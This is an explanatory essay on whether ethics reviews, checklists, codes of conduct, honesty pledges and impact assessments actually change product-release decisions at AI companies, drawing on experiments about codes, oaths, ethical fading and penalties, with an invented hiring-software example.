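# Do structured ethics reviews and checklists change decisions inside AI companies?

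## What a structured ethics review is, and what counts as a changed decision

A structured ethics review is a fixed procedure that a project must pass through, in which someone asks set questions about harm and records the answers. AI companies use these reviews to decide what to develop, what to release and on what terms. The practice is new. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of people who do this work, the earliest from 2019. The early studies mostly describe improvised efforts by individual advocates, while those from 2023 onwards describe dedicated staff, standard documentation and compulsory checklists. Adoption has clearly grown, but it is harder to tell whether the procedures change what companies release or mostly record decisions that managers would have made anyway.

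### The instruments

Companies usually combine several instruments, which touch a decision at different points.

A code of ethics is a written statement of the conduct an organisation or profession expects. It is the tool least tied to any particular decision, because no project has to wait for someone to consult it. An engineer reads it on joining, perhaps signs it, and the organisation hopes she will remember it when a doubtful case comes up months later.

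An ethics checklist is a list of items that a team considers or confirms before work proceeds. It reminds the team of steps it would otherwise have forgotten, such as testing a speech recogniser on regional accents. The team decides how to respond to each item, and the people completing the checklist are often the ones who want to ship. Deng and colleagues report that data scientists and product managers now rewrite checklist items to fit their own tools and routines, which makes the lists easier to use but presumably also easier to weaken.

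An impact assessment is a form or report in which a team describes a system's likely harms and planned remedies before release. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) defines the activity as the systematic identification of benefits, risks and mitigations. The assessment puts the team's reasoning in writing, so a second person can read and dispute it. In its Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft (2022) tells teams to complete the assessment while they are still defining the product and to get the reviewers' approval before development starts. Teams can then address a harm by revising the design on paper, without delaying the launch as they would if they found it a week beforehand.

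A review board is a group that examines proposals and either advises on them or decides them. It can include people with no stake in the launch. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier compare internal and external boards in *How to design an AI ethics board*. Internal boards get information more easily, but management can disband them at will. External boards are more independent and can bind the company by contract, which is why the three expect few companies to agree to one. In 2023, they knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content moderation.

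A release gate is a point in development that a product cannot pass without a recorded approval. PDMA's *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* describes a similar practice in product management, where firms commit to a product one stage at a time, with go-or-kill criteria and named gatekeepers at each gate. According to University at Buffalo's *Decision Gate 4*, some businesses have "gates" that are actually review points, where projects are rarely cancelled.

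A real gate differs from a review point in that its reviewers hold the decision right, the formal power to approve, delay or stop a release, rather than only the power to advise. Codes, checklists and assessments supply reminders and information, but they don't give anyone that power. A company has to assign it separately, so it can have all five instruments and still have no reviewer who can block a release.

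### One product, from intake form to follow-up

Take an imaginary company whose software ranks job applicants for employers. The steps below are generic, though Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* lays out a similar sequence.

The product manager starts by filling in an intake form. He describes what the software does, whose data it uses and whom it could harm, and states whether it falls under a listed category of sensitive use. Microsoft has three such categories: denying someone a consequential service such as employment or housing, creating a significant risk of physical or psychological harm, and infringing human rights. Software that ranks job applicants falls under the first. At this stage the product manager makes every decision, including how to describe the product. If he writes that it "sorts CVs" when it actually screens out candidates, a reviewer may never contact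 him.

The next step is triage. A reviewer close to the team reads the form and either clears the product, attaches guidance from an earlier case, or sends it on for full assessment. She decides how much scrutiny the product gets but cannot refuse the launch. If she clears a product by mistake, the error is hard to correct because the product gets no further review.

For the assessment, the team and the reviewer name the groups who might fare worse, choose measurements, and write down beforehand which results would be good enough. For example, they might require that the share of qualified applicants the software overlooks be at most two percentage points higher for older applicants than for younger ones. Under the fairness part of Microsoft's standard, teams similarly document any minimum level of performance for all groups and any maximum gap between them. If reviewers must approve the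 assessment before development starts, they hold a decision right at this step. Otherwise, the product manager can file the document and proceed without their approval.

A working group or board then reads the file and makes a recommendation, which is advisory unless the company has said otherwise. Schuett and colleagues think it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. Even an external board with a contract cannot force compliance, because the most the company faces legally is contractual liability. Boards can still put informal pressure on the company by publishing their view, and members can resign.

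A senior executive or leadership team makes the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying that, after the risk assessment, leaders will ask for more testing, require more mitigations, or approve the model. That list does not include refusing approval, although elsewhere in the same document the developer promises to stop development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk.

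Suppose the executive approves the hiring software on two conditions: a recruiter must read every application that the software ranks in the bottom half, and the company may sell it in only two countries. Somebody must then verify both conditions before launch. If the reviewer must sign off, she gains a decision right, but if the product manager confirms the conditions himself, that right returns to him. Microsoft's standard falls between these two arrangements for several of its goals. A missed release criterion does not by itself stop a release, but the team consults the reviewers and documents a plan for managing the gap until it can close it.

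Follow-up begins after launch. Microsoft asks teams to revisit the assessment at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before each new release stage. By then, the important power is the power to restrict or withdraw a product that already has paying customers. Reviewers who had real influence before launch may have none afterward, unless the executive's approval lapses if any of its conditions isn't met.

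### A scale of outcomes

"The review changed the decision" can mean very different things. Five outcomes cover most cases, in rough order of how far the release departs from the team's plan:

1. Nothing changes. The team ships what it intended to ship.
2. The wording changes. The documentation, a warning or a marketing claim is different, and the software is the same.
3. The team adds a safeguard, such as a human check or a filter.
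4. The company delays the release, or narrows it to fewer users, uses or places.
5. The company stops the release.

The order ranks changes by how far they depart from the plan, which only loosely tracks how much harm they avoid. A blunt warning that leads a hospital to leave a tool switched off may protect more people than a weak filter, and a delay has no benefit if nobody changes the product. Parts of a single request can also rank differently, as when Microsoft declined to support face recognition at traffic stops but agreed to a trial inside prisons with safeguards.

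Environmental impact assessments, which developers have submitted for decades, show why the scale is necessary. *EIA as Regulation* (Christensen, Kørnøv and Nielsen, 2005) examined Danish projects that went through assessment and found that developers modified more than 90% of them during the formal process, mostly in minor ways. That result can be cited as evidence that assessments work or that they change little. In about half of the cases, developers had also changed the project before they formally applied, and a count that begins with the application would miss those changes.

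### Why counting blocked projects misleads

The obvious measure of a review is the number of projects it has stopped. It can err badly in both directions.

It is too low when teams anticipate the review. A product manager who expects a refusal may drop or redesign the idea before filling in any form, and the reviewers will have no record of the change. Competition authorities have the same difficulty with mergers. The UK government's *The deterrent effect of competition authorities' work* (2017), a literature review, notes that an authority with few cases may be poor at detecting breaches, or may have deterred them so well that few remain. Surveys it covers suggest that firms abandon around 4–18% of potential mergers, and restructure 2–15%, because they expect the authority to object. A VoxEU column cites a 2007 survey of legal professionals in which firms abandoned or altered about five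 mergers for every one that the UK authorities blocked or modified. The column calls this ratio a lower bound because the survey left out plans that firms dropped before consulting outside lawyers.

The parallel with merger control is limited because a competition authority can prohibit a merger, and the firms' lawyers know that. Teams have much less reason to anticipate an ethics reviewer who can only advise. A company whose reviews have never stopped a project therefore cannot claim that they deter bad projects without further evidence. It would need to show plans that teams abandoned or rewrote because they expected a review. Anticipation may also be unhelpful if teams learn to avoid the phrases that trigger triage, or abandon harmless ideas because the paperwork looks daunting.

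The count of blocked or changed projects can also be too high. Products change before launch for many reasons: a lawyer objects, a large customer asks for an audit log, a test fails, or the budget shrinks. If an ethics review was under way, its staff may sincerely credit the change to the review. A project that was already failing commercially is especially easy to stop. The relevant measure is the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what the company decided and what it would have decided without the review.

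### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a company plans 200 launches in a year. Assessors read the planning documents and flag 80 launches as raising serious questions of harm. The company randomly assigns 40 of the flagged launches to the ethics review and the other 40 to only the ordinary legal, security and quality checks. The teams in the second group never learn about the flag.

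| Outcome | Reviewed (40) | Not reviewed (40) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 16 | 24 | −8 |
| Wording changes | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Safeguard added | 9 | 6 | +3 |
| Delayed or narrowed | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Stopped | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Of the 40 reviewed launches, 24 (60%) changed, compared with 16 (40%) in the comparison group, so the best estimate is that the review changed 8 launches, a difference of 20 percentage points. If changes of wording do not count, the totals are 14 and 8, and the estimate falls to 6 launches. A company could truthfully cite the 60% in its annual report, and a critic could truthfully reply that the review stopped one product out of 200, but neither figure measures the review's effect.

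With 40 launches in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about −1 to 41 points, so chance alone might account for the difference. A single stopped product against none is no evidence either way. The estimate of 8 would also be too low if teams, expecting hard questions, had dropped six ideas before the assessors saw the plans, because those ideas would be missing from both columns. To catch them, the company would have to assign reviews at random before teams began planning, and tell each team whether it would face one.

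Few companies would let 40 products flagged as risky go out without the extra scrutiny and keep a written record of having done so. Introducing a new review in different divisions at different times, in random order, would be easier to defend. The divisions still waiting for the review would serve as a comparison group.

### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave an early reason to doubt that written procedures govern what people do. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. A school, hospital or firm that has the expected offices and procedures gains legitimacy and resources. But general rules fit particular cases badly, and following them strictly reduces efficiency. So organisations let daily activity diverge from the formal structure, which Meyer and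 Rowan called decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague, collect little data on results and carry out inspections only as a formality.

Meyer and Rowan thought that people inside such organisations mostly act in good faith, and that their shared confidence helps keep the work going. A decoupled ethics review can therefore have sincere reviewers and careful forms but no effect on releases. Meyer and Rowan expected ceremony to matter most where outputs are hard to appraise. This applies to ethics reviews because it is very hard to appraise a harm that never happened.

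Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, applied the idea of decoupling to technology companies, drawing on 25 interviews, mainly with people who work on AI ethics. They distinguish two forms. In a gap between policy and practice, the company requires an assessment but teams skip it. In a gap between means and ends, every team completes the assessment but the products come out much as they would have without it. They think AI ethics is likely to show the second gap, partly because its results are hard to measure. The figure companies can most easily produce, the share of projects with a completed form, can reveal only skipped assessments, and it could be 100% even if the assessments changed no decisions.

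### Kinds of evidence

Most of what researchers know about AI companies comes from asking their staff. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops and two used controlled experiments. Researchers can learn from interviews who overruled whom and at what stage a team first went to the reviewers, but not how often a launch would have changed anyway. People who left a company in frustration may also remember it differently from those who stayed.

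Experiments can include a comparison group, which interviews lack. Researchers can randomly assign people to sign a code or work through a set procedure, and watch what they do. They can also test mechanisms that might help or undermine a review, such as ethical fading, in which people stop noticing the ethical side of a decision, and moral licensing, in which people behave less well because they did something good earlier. But experiments are less realistic, since a participant with a few dollars at stake does not face the pressure of a product launch.

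Surveys and company records cover many firms and can show whether those with codes and ethics programmes have less misconduct. But firms that adopt such programmes may already differ from the rest, or may have adopted them after a scandal, so a correlation in either direction may not reflect the programmes' effect. Medicine and research ethics offer trials and audits of checklists and boards in working institutions, some with objective outcomes such as deaths. However, results from a surgical team treating one patient may not apply to a product team with a million users it will never meet.

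Documented release decisions are the most direct evidence of whether reviews change what companies do. They can show that a company delayed, narrowed or stopped a particular product, and sometimes who had the power to do so. But companies choose which of these decisions to publish, and a product that a team dropped before filling in the review form seldom leaves a record.

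## Experiments on codes, pledges and ethical decision procedures

Most experiments on codes, pledges and decision procedures cover only part of what has to happen before a product changes. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, studies engineers' "ethical sensitivity", which she defines as their propensity to notice, analyse and act on the aspects of their work that affect society. A procedure may help engineers notice a problem without making them more likely to act on it. For example, an engineer can see that a training set contains few older faces, work out who will be harmed, and still ship the product to meet the launch date.

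### Developers and the ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 2018. It intends the code "to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". In *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code achieves this aim in a study of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

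Participants responded to 11 vignettes, each a short description of a dilemma at work. The researchers adapted most of them from a forum where programmers ask each other for advice, and took three from an earlier study of business students. They favoured dilemmas that had divided a pilot group, since people don't need a code to settle easy cases. The topics included collecting users' data, honesty towards customers and taking code home. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected official tests and cut the car's pollution only during them. For each vignette, participants chose between two actions or said that they were unsure.

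All participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The control group read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other group read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of the code, and could open the full text in another tab.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any vignette, among students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers left out students who had neither opened the full code nor spent 30 seconds on the page that described the company. In the emissions vignette, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose to write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

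The experiment is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a modest one. McNamara and colleagues report no power calculation, although they acknowledge that a larger sample might have given significant results. With groups of this size, a test on a single vignette has a good chance of detecting a shift only if it exceeds about 25 percentage points among the professionals, or 30 among the students. On the vignette about users' data, 56% of those who saw the code chose the second of the two actions, compared with 42% of those who did not. That gap is among the widest across the 11 vignettes and could easily be due to chance. But a real shift of 14 points would matter to a company, and this experiment would probably have missed it.

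The control group had also read a sentence about ethics. The experiment therefore compared a full code with a general statement that ethics matters, and did not test whether either is better than saying nothing about ethics. McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments in other fields in which people who had a code made fewer unethical choices, and others that found no effect.

After the vignettes, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had chosen to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might decide better if they saw how their own choices resemble notorious cases. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't control which students knew about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already be more scrupulous. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal,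 which had cost Volkswagen about $30 billion by then. Far more of them must have heard of it, so mentioning it probably also depended on being willing to write a comment.

### Pledges

Signing a pledge takes more commitment than reading a code, and for some years psychologists thought they had found a simple way to make pledges work. In 2012 Shu, Mazar and three colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed the declaration at the top instead of at the bottom. Governments tried the idea. In the first laboratory experiment, with 101 students, moving the signature changed the performance that people claimed by 1.05 standard deviations, a very large effect for such a small change. (Psychologists call this measure *d* and usually regard 0.2 as small.) In a field study of 13,488 car insurance customers, those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more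 miles than those who signed at the bottom.

*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 people, which found no effect. The team included all five original researchers, and one study repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. The team also re-examined the insurance data and found that the two groups' odometer readings had differed by about 15,000 miles before the study began, although random assignment should have made them nearly equal. *Clusterfake*, a post on Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises published research, states that the insurance study contains fabricated data. The journal has retracted the 2012 paper.

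A second well-known result also failed to replicate. In 2008 Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported that people who tried to recall the Ten Commandments later claimed 1.45 fewer solved puzzles than people who recalled ten books from school. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* combines 25 attempts to repeat the experiment under one protocol. In the main analysis, of 4,674 people, those who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.31. A general moral reminder seems to do very little, which is discouraging for a company that relies on a values statement.

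Neither failure shows that pledges are useless. Kristal and colleagues compared two positions for a signature, and most of their studies lacked a no-signature control group. Mazar, who worked on both papers, notes on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers account for their data, that several studies found less cheating with a pledge than without one. In another study, on university exams, the pledge increased cheating.

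The largest test so far is by Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They recruited 21,506 people in the UK and the US to earn money in a sorting task and then report their own earnings, on which they paid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Participants could lie without penalty. One group took no oath, and each of the others took one of 21 oaths. The researchers give the wordings and results in an earlier preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good* (2024). These are some of them:

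| Oath | Average share of income declared | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain: "I will provide honest information in this study" | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Names the act: "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| States the rule: "misreporting is forbidden in this study" | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Invokes honour: "I hereby swear upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
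| Invokes character: "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| Invokes trust: "To earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Across all 21 oaths, the average gain was 3.9 percentage points (*d* = 0.09). Ten oaths did significantly better than no oath, by an estimated 4.5 to 8.5 points. The best one named exactly what the person was about to do, and the next best stated the rule. Appeals to honour, character and trust had no significant effect. Oaths worked slightly better immediately before the report than at the start of the session (87.4% against 85.0%). Typing out the oath instead of ticking a box made little difference on average, but it raised the best oath's gain from 5.0 points to 12.6.

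The ranking of the oaths is less certain than their overall effect. After Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the 20 other oaths did significantly better than the plain one. The experts who helped design the oaths also predicted the ranking very poorly, with a correlation of 0.07 between prediction and result. A company's ethics staff would probably predict no better, so they should test the wording of a form before relying on it.

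Other experiments mostly show that pledges have some effect, but the results vary. *Why a Simple Promise Makes People More Honest* (Urban, 2025) describes three experiments with 7,200 people in Norway and the US in which unenforceable promises reduced lying. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small effect across a series of studies (*d* = 0.13), and in one of them the oath increased dishonesty. *Honesty Pledges to reduce Unethical Behavior* covers four online studies with more than 5,000 people, in which a pledge that participants only read, without identifying themselves, was mostly ineffective. Repeating the pledge with each new task made it work better. By that evidence, a declaration that staff sign once, when they are hired, is a weak design.

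Two of the smaller studies come closer to testing what an AI company would want from a pledge. In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, online workers who took an oath were much less likely to tell the biggest possible lie, but they shirked the task about as often as workers who took none. An impact assessment needs effort as well as truthfulness, because a team can fill in every box honestly with little thought. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41% when future managers could sign a truth-telling oath, although the evidence for the overall fall is weak (p = 0.070, one-sided). The oath had much more effect on lies that hurt the other player than on lies that benefited both. A product team that plays down a risk may well believe that its customers will be better off with the product, and the oath had less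 effect on lies of that kind.

Pledges are most promising on the intake form, where a product manager describes a product that the reviewers have not seen. Hafenbrädl, who worked on the large oath experiment, suggests in IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* that oaths may be especially useful where employees report information that is hard to verify. In the earlier example of hiring software, the manager might have to type, directly above the description, that he has listed every point at which the software ranks or rejects an applicant. This could discourage him from writing "sorts CVs" if he knows that ranking applicants is a decision about people, but it would not help if he had never thought of it that way. Shalvi, a behavioural economist who wrote a commentary on the oath experiment, says in Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest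 Behavior* that researchers still need to repeat the experiment in the field.

### RESOLVEDD, a decision procedure in nine steps

Some ethicists offer a method for working through a dilemma. Pfeiffer and Forsberg published one of these, RESOLVEDD, in *Ethics on the Job* (1993), a textbook for students with no background in philosophy. Its name is made up of the initials of its nine steps. Suppose that the team behind the hiring software learns, a week before a demonstration to a customer, that the software overlooks qualified applicants over 50 more often than younger ones. The team would proceed like this:

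1. **Review** the facts: the size of the gap, the data behind it, and what the team has promised the customer.
2. **Estimate** the problem, which here is a conflict between keeping a promise and treating older applicants fairly.
3. List the possible **solutions**. The team could go ahead and say nothing, go ahead and disclose the gap, or postpone.
4. Set out the main **outcomes** of each one, such as a lost sale or a complaint of age discrimination.
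5. Describe the **likely impact** on people's lives, including those of applicants who will never know why they heard nothing.
6. Name the **values** that each solution upholds or violates.
7. **Evaluate** the solutions against one another.
8. **Decide** on one, and work out its details.
9. **Defend** the decision against the most serious objections.

RESOLVEDD doesn't prescribe an ethical theory, so the team supplies its own values. The last step is the most demanding because people must write down the strongest argument against what they want to do. But a team could complete all nine steps and still defend going ahead in silence.

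Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, tried RESOLVEDD with five teams of bachelor's students at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland. Over ten weeks, each team designed and prototyped a futuristic product. The course required them to use RESOLVEDD and present their ethical reasoning on a poster. Vakkuri and Kemell interviewed each team afterwards.

The students disliked RESOLVEDD. One team called it a burden that they remembered only when they "had already designed something", and another complained that it gave them no answers. The teams talked the issues over among themselves and then used RESOLVEDD to write up what they had discussed. Nobody came to want to keep using it. The method left a written record of what each team had decided and why, but it did not help them work out who would be accountable for the product. Some argued that they were not accountable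 because they had built only a prototype, and others said the user was responsible.

Even so, at least one team changed its design after discussing how people might misuse its product, a kind of vehicle. The team decided to register each vehicle biometrically so that only its owner could use it. A company would count this sort of safeguard as a successful result of a review, although adding one to a student prototype takes almost no money or effort.

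Vakkuri and Kemell conclude that the mere presence of an ethical tool makes developers take more responsibility, even when they use it unwillingly. Their study can't support a claim that strong, because every team had to use the tool. A sixth team with no method, but with an instruction to spend an hour discussing misuse, might have thought of the same lock. Vakkuri and Kemell partly concede this when they say that another method might have worked as well. The study is better evidence about the effect of making ethical work compulsory. The teams did the work because the course required it, and they said they would otherwise have spent the time finishing the product and competing with the other teams.

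### What ethics training improves

Companies often teach methods like RESOLVEDD in training courses. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* (Waples, Antes and colleagues, 2009) combined evaluations of 25 business ethics programmes and found a minimal effect on ethical perceptions, awareness and behaviour. The results for scientists are more encouraging. *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (Watts, Medeiros and colleagues, 2017) combined 66 studies and concluded that courses for scientists had become considerably more effective over the previous decade.

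Ethics training mainly improves knowledge and reasoning. Evaluators usually give trainees a test or written cases, often soon after the course ends, because it is much harder to observe what people do at work a year later. An engineer who scores well on questions about consent can probably recognise when a dataset includes people who never agreed to be in it. Whether she would delay a launch over it depends on other things, such as how the company treated the last person who did.

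### Datasheets and assessment templates

Unlike training, documents about a particular dataset or product reach people while they are working. A datasheet is a short document that accompanies a dataset and records how its makers collected the data, its recommended uses and its limits. In an experiment with 23 machine learning engineers, Boyd gave some of them a datasheet. According to a summary by Mishra in a university course presentation, all but one of the engineers who had the datasheet opened it. They were more likely than the others to mention potential ethical problems as they worked, and they relied heavily on the datasheet when working out the details of a problem.

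The experiment is small, but it has a comparison group of practitioners and measures something other than their opinion of the tool. Its result is ambiguous, because an engineer who mentions a problem may have become more alert or may only have read about the problem in the datasheet. The difference hardly matters to a company if the datasheet is thorough. But if the datasheet omits the most serious problem, an engineer who relies on it may be less likely to look for that problem herself.

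Impact assessment templates raise the same issue. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, had 38 students on an AI ethics course fill in one of three real templates, from Microsoft, the Canadian government and the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. The students worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a user representative. Each team assessed an imaginary video chatbot that either had no fixed purpose or interviewed job applicants. Students answered the same questions before and after the exercise, which took place in one 80-minute class.

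Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. On a five-point scale, average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and the responsibility students assigned to machine learning experts rose from 4.24 to 4.50. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and describe these figures as suggestive. Every group used a template, so an hour's conversation about chatbots without one might have had the same effect.

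The differences between templates are more informative. Five students named stereotyping as a top concern only after the exercise, and all five had used the Microsoft template, which prompts users to consider it. Several students began to worry about children after using the US template, the only one with a question about them. The students seem to have noticed the harms their form mentioned. Whoever writes the questions therefore influences which harms a team discusses, and a harm missing from the form may get less attention than it would in an open discussion.

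The students found the templates less useful as a guide to action. One thought Microsoft's was good at identifying harms but "not very helpful in suggestions for mitigation". Another observed that many of the Canadian questions asked whether the organisation had a procedure for some problem, without specifying what the procedure had to contain. The Canadian template also calculates a risk score that determines which safeguards a project needs. One student wanted to see which answers would lower the score. A team could use that information to make its product safer, or just to pick the answers that give a lower score.

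### From a vignette to a launch

In a real case, a developer first has to notice the ethical problem. The vignettes in the ACM experiment described the problems to participants, so the experiment measured only what they said they would do about them. It could not show whether a code helps developers notice problems during ordinary work.

A developer who answers a vignette by saying he would refuse to write the cheating software risks nothing, whereas at work he might lose a bonus or his manager's goodwill. This is a reason to expect any benefit found in a vignette to shrink at work. But at work an engineer can also cite the code to her manager as grounds for refusing, which a questionnaire answered alone can't measure. The experiment tested whether the code changes private judgement, so its null result is little evidence about whether the code strengthens the position of an engineer who has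 already decided to refuse.

Results from students are also weaker evidence of how professionals would behave. Vakkuri and Kemell defend their choice of participants by citing research in which students and professional software engineers performed much alike. On the emissions vignette, however, 12 of the 63 students (19%) chose to write the cheating software across both conditions, compared with 42 of the 105 professionals (40%). The two samples differed in age and recruitment as well as experience, so working in the industry may not explain the gap. Still, a procedure that makes students more careful may not do the same for people with a product to ship.

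The experiments provide stronger evidence that procedures help people notice ethical problems than that they help people act on them. Datasheets and templates led people to name harms they might otherwise have missed. The best evidence on conduct comes from games about reporting small sums of money, where the right answer was obvious and participants faced no pressure from a manager. McNamara and colleagues recount that software engineers at Volkswagen noticed what the emissions software was for and objected to management. The engineers did not take their concerns to the authorities, and the company sold the cars.

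## Experiments on ethical fading and moral licensing

An ethics review that has no effect wastes some of a team's time, but one that makes the team behave worse does more damage. Ethical fading could cause this if the procedure leads people to treat an ethical decision as a matter of forms and deadlines, and moral licensing could cause it if a team that has conscientiously completed an assessment then feels free to be less careful. Penalties sometimes backfire, although it is less clear that ethical fading is the reason. Much of the best-known evidence for moral licensing has failed to replicate.

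### How the ethical side of a decision fades

In *Ethical Fading*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) argued that people often act unethically by deceiving themselves, pursuing their own interests while believing that they have kept to their principles. Four things make this easier, and all could occur in the team that makes the hiring software. Euphemisms help, because a team that talks about "edge cases" doesn't have to talk about applicants over 50. Small steps also help. If the team accepted a gap of two percentage points between age groups at the last release, three points looks like a minor change, and later so does four. People also misjudge causes, for instance by blaming the customer who misuses a tool and overlooking how its design encouraged the misuse. Finally, people see a situation from their own position, which limits how well they can imagine anyone else's.

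For this reason, Tenbrunsel and Messick expected ethics training to have little effect. A course can teach an engineer how to reason about discrimination, but she will not use the lesson if she thinks she is only fixing a ranking bug.

*Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) divides a decision into three phases. Beforehand, people predict that they will act on their values. When they decide, they ask what makes sense for them at that moment, and the ethical considerations fade. Afterwards, they remember acting better than they did. Ethical Systems' *Decision Making* describes a study in which Woodzicka and LaFrance asked young women how they would respond to sexually harassing questions in a job interview. Most predicted that they would refuse to answer at least one. When other women faced the same questions in a staged interview, none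 refused. A product team's sincere promise to postpone a launch if a test goes badly may be no better at predicting what the team will do. That is a reason to write down release criteria early and have someone outside the team enforce them.

Experimenters can change how people behave by changing how they describe a task. The National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002), a review of research on shared resources, describes an experiment in which people read news briefs about business strategy and then decided, over six rounds, whether to contribute to a common good. People who had read about entrepreneurial strategies cooperated in about 39% of the rounds, compared with 75% for people who had read about cooperative strategies. Rees and colleagues cite similar studies in which people were less generous in a game called "Wall Street" than in one with identical payoffs called "community".

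These results show that context affects conduct, but they do not show that anyone overlooked an ethical question. Someone who has just read about entrepreneurs may knowingly decide that self-interest is acceptable in this game. The same doubt applies to much of the evidence that Rees and colleagues assemble. For example, negotiators who could win $100 misrepresented their position more often than those who could win $1. Other researchers have explained this as negotiators deliberately weighing costs and benefits. Rees and colleagues propose fading as an alternative but do not test the two explanations against each other.

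In an experiment by Kern and Chugh, negotiators who thought of the outcome as a possible loss lied more than those who thought of it as a possible gain, but only under time pressure. An automatic response explains that pattern better than calculation does, since people who were calculating would presumably still have lied when they had longer to think. If the result carries over to companies, the week before a launch is a bad time for an ethics review, because the team is in a hurry and risks missing a date it has promised to customers.

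### Small penalties that increase cheating

The best-known experiments on ethical fading concern penalties. *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports three studies of people whose own interests conflicted with the common good. According to the National Academies review, part of which Messick co-wrote, participants decided hypothetically whether to keep an agreement to reduce pollution. Some faced no penalty for breaking it, while others faced a small fine with little chance of detection.

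In the first two studies, people who faced a weak penalty cooperated less than people who faced none. The second study also asked how they saw the choice, and the penalty made them more likely to see it as a business decision instead of an ethical one. Strong penalties did reduce cheating, but only among people who saw the choice as a business decision, and people who saw it as an ethical decision rarely cheated at any penalty level.

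Tenbrunsel and Messick explain the pattern by two effects. The signalling effect is that a penalty changes what kind of decision people think they face. The processing effect is that only people who see a business decision weigh the size of the fine against the profit. Invented figures for 100 managers show how the two combine. Suppose 10% of the managers who see an ethical decision cheat in every condition, while among those who see a business decision, 80% cheat with no fine, 70% with a weak fine and 10% with a strong one.

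| Penalty | See an ethical decision | See a business decision | Managers who cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 6 + 32 = 38 |
| Weak fine | 30 | 70 | 3 + 49 = 52 |
| Strong fine | 30 | 70 | 3 + 7 = 10 |

The weak fine deters some of the managers who calculate, but it also leads 30 more managers to calculate, and that outweighs the deterrence.

*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) found a similar result outside the laboratory, at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Lateness in those centres rose and settled at about twice its earlier level, with no comparable change in the other four. Twelve weeks later the six centres dropped the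 fine, but parents kept arriving late just as often.

The parents may have come to see the extra time as something they had bought. But Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that does not involve fading. Parents had not known what the centre would do about repeated lateness, and they learned from the fine that the worst it would do was charge them a few dollars. *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* suggests that sanctions may also undermine people's trust in each other's motives. If colleagues seem to behave well only because the company would otherwise punish them, people have less reason to behave well voluntarily.

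A company would need to know which explanation is right, because the remedies differ. If staff no longer notice the ethical question, the company should change the wording it uses in forms and meetings so that they see the people at risk. If staff have learned that the worst consequence is mild, new wording will achieve nothing and the company has to make the consequence more severe. If they have lost trust in each other, making voluntary good conduct more visible would help.

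Weak penalties have backfired in other experiments too. In one-shot investment games, one player sends money to a second, the trustee, and asks for a certain amount back. Without a threat of a penalty, trustees typically returned something, though less than the investor had requested. Under a severe threat, most returned the full amount requested, but under a weak threat the most common choice was to return nothing. Trustees responded the same way whether the investor had chosen to make the threat or chance had imposed it, so they were probably not just retaliating against an investor who distrusted them.

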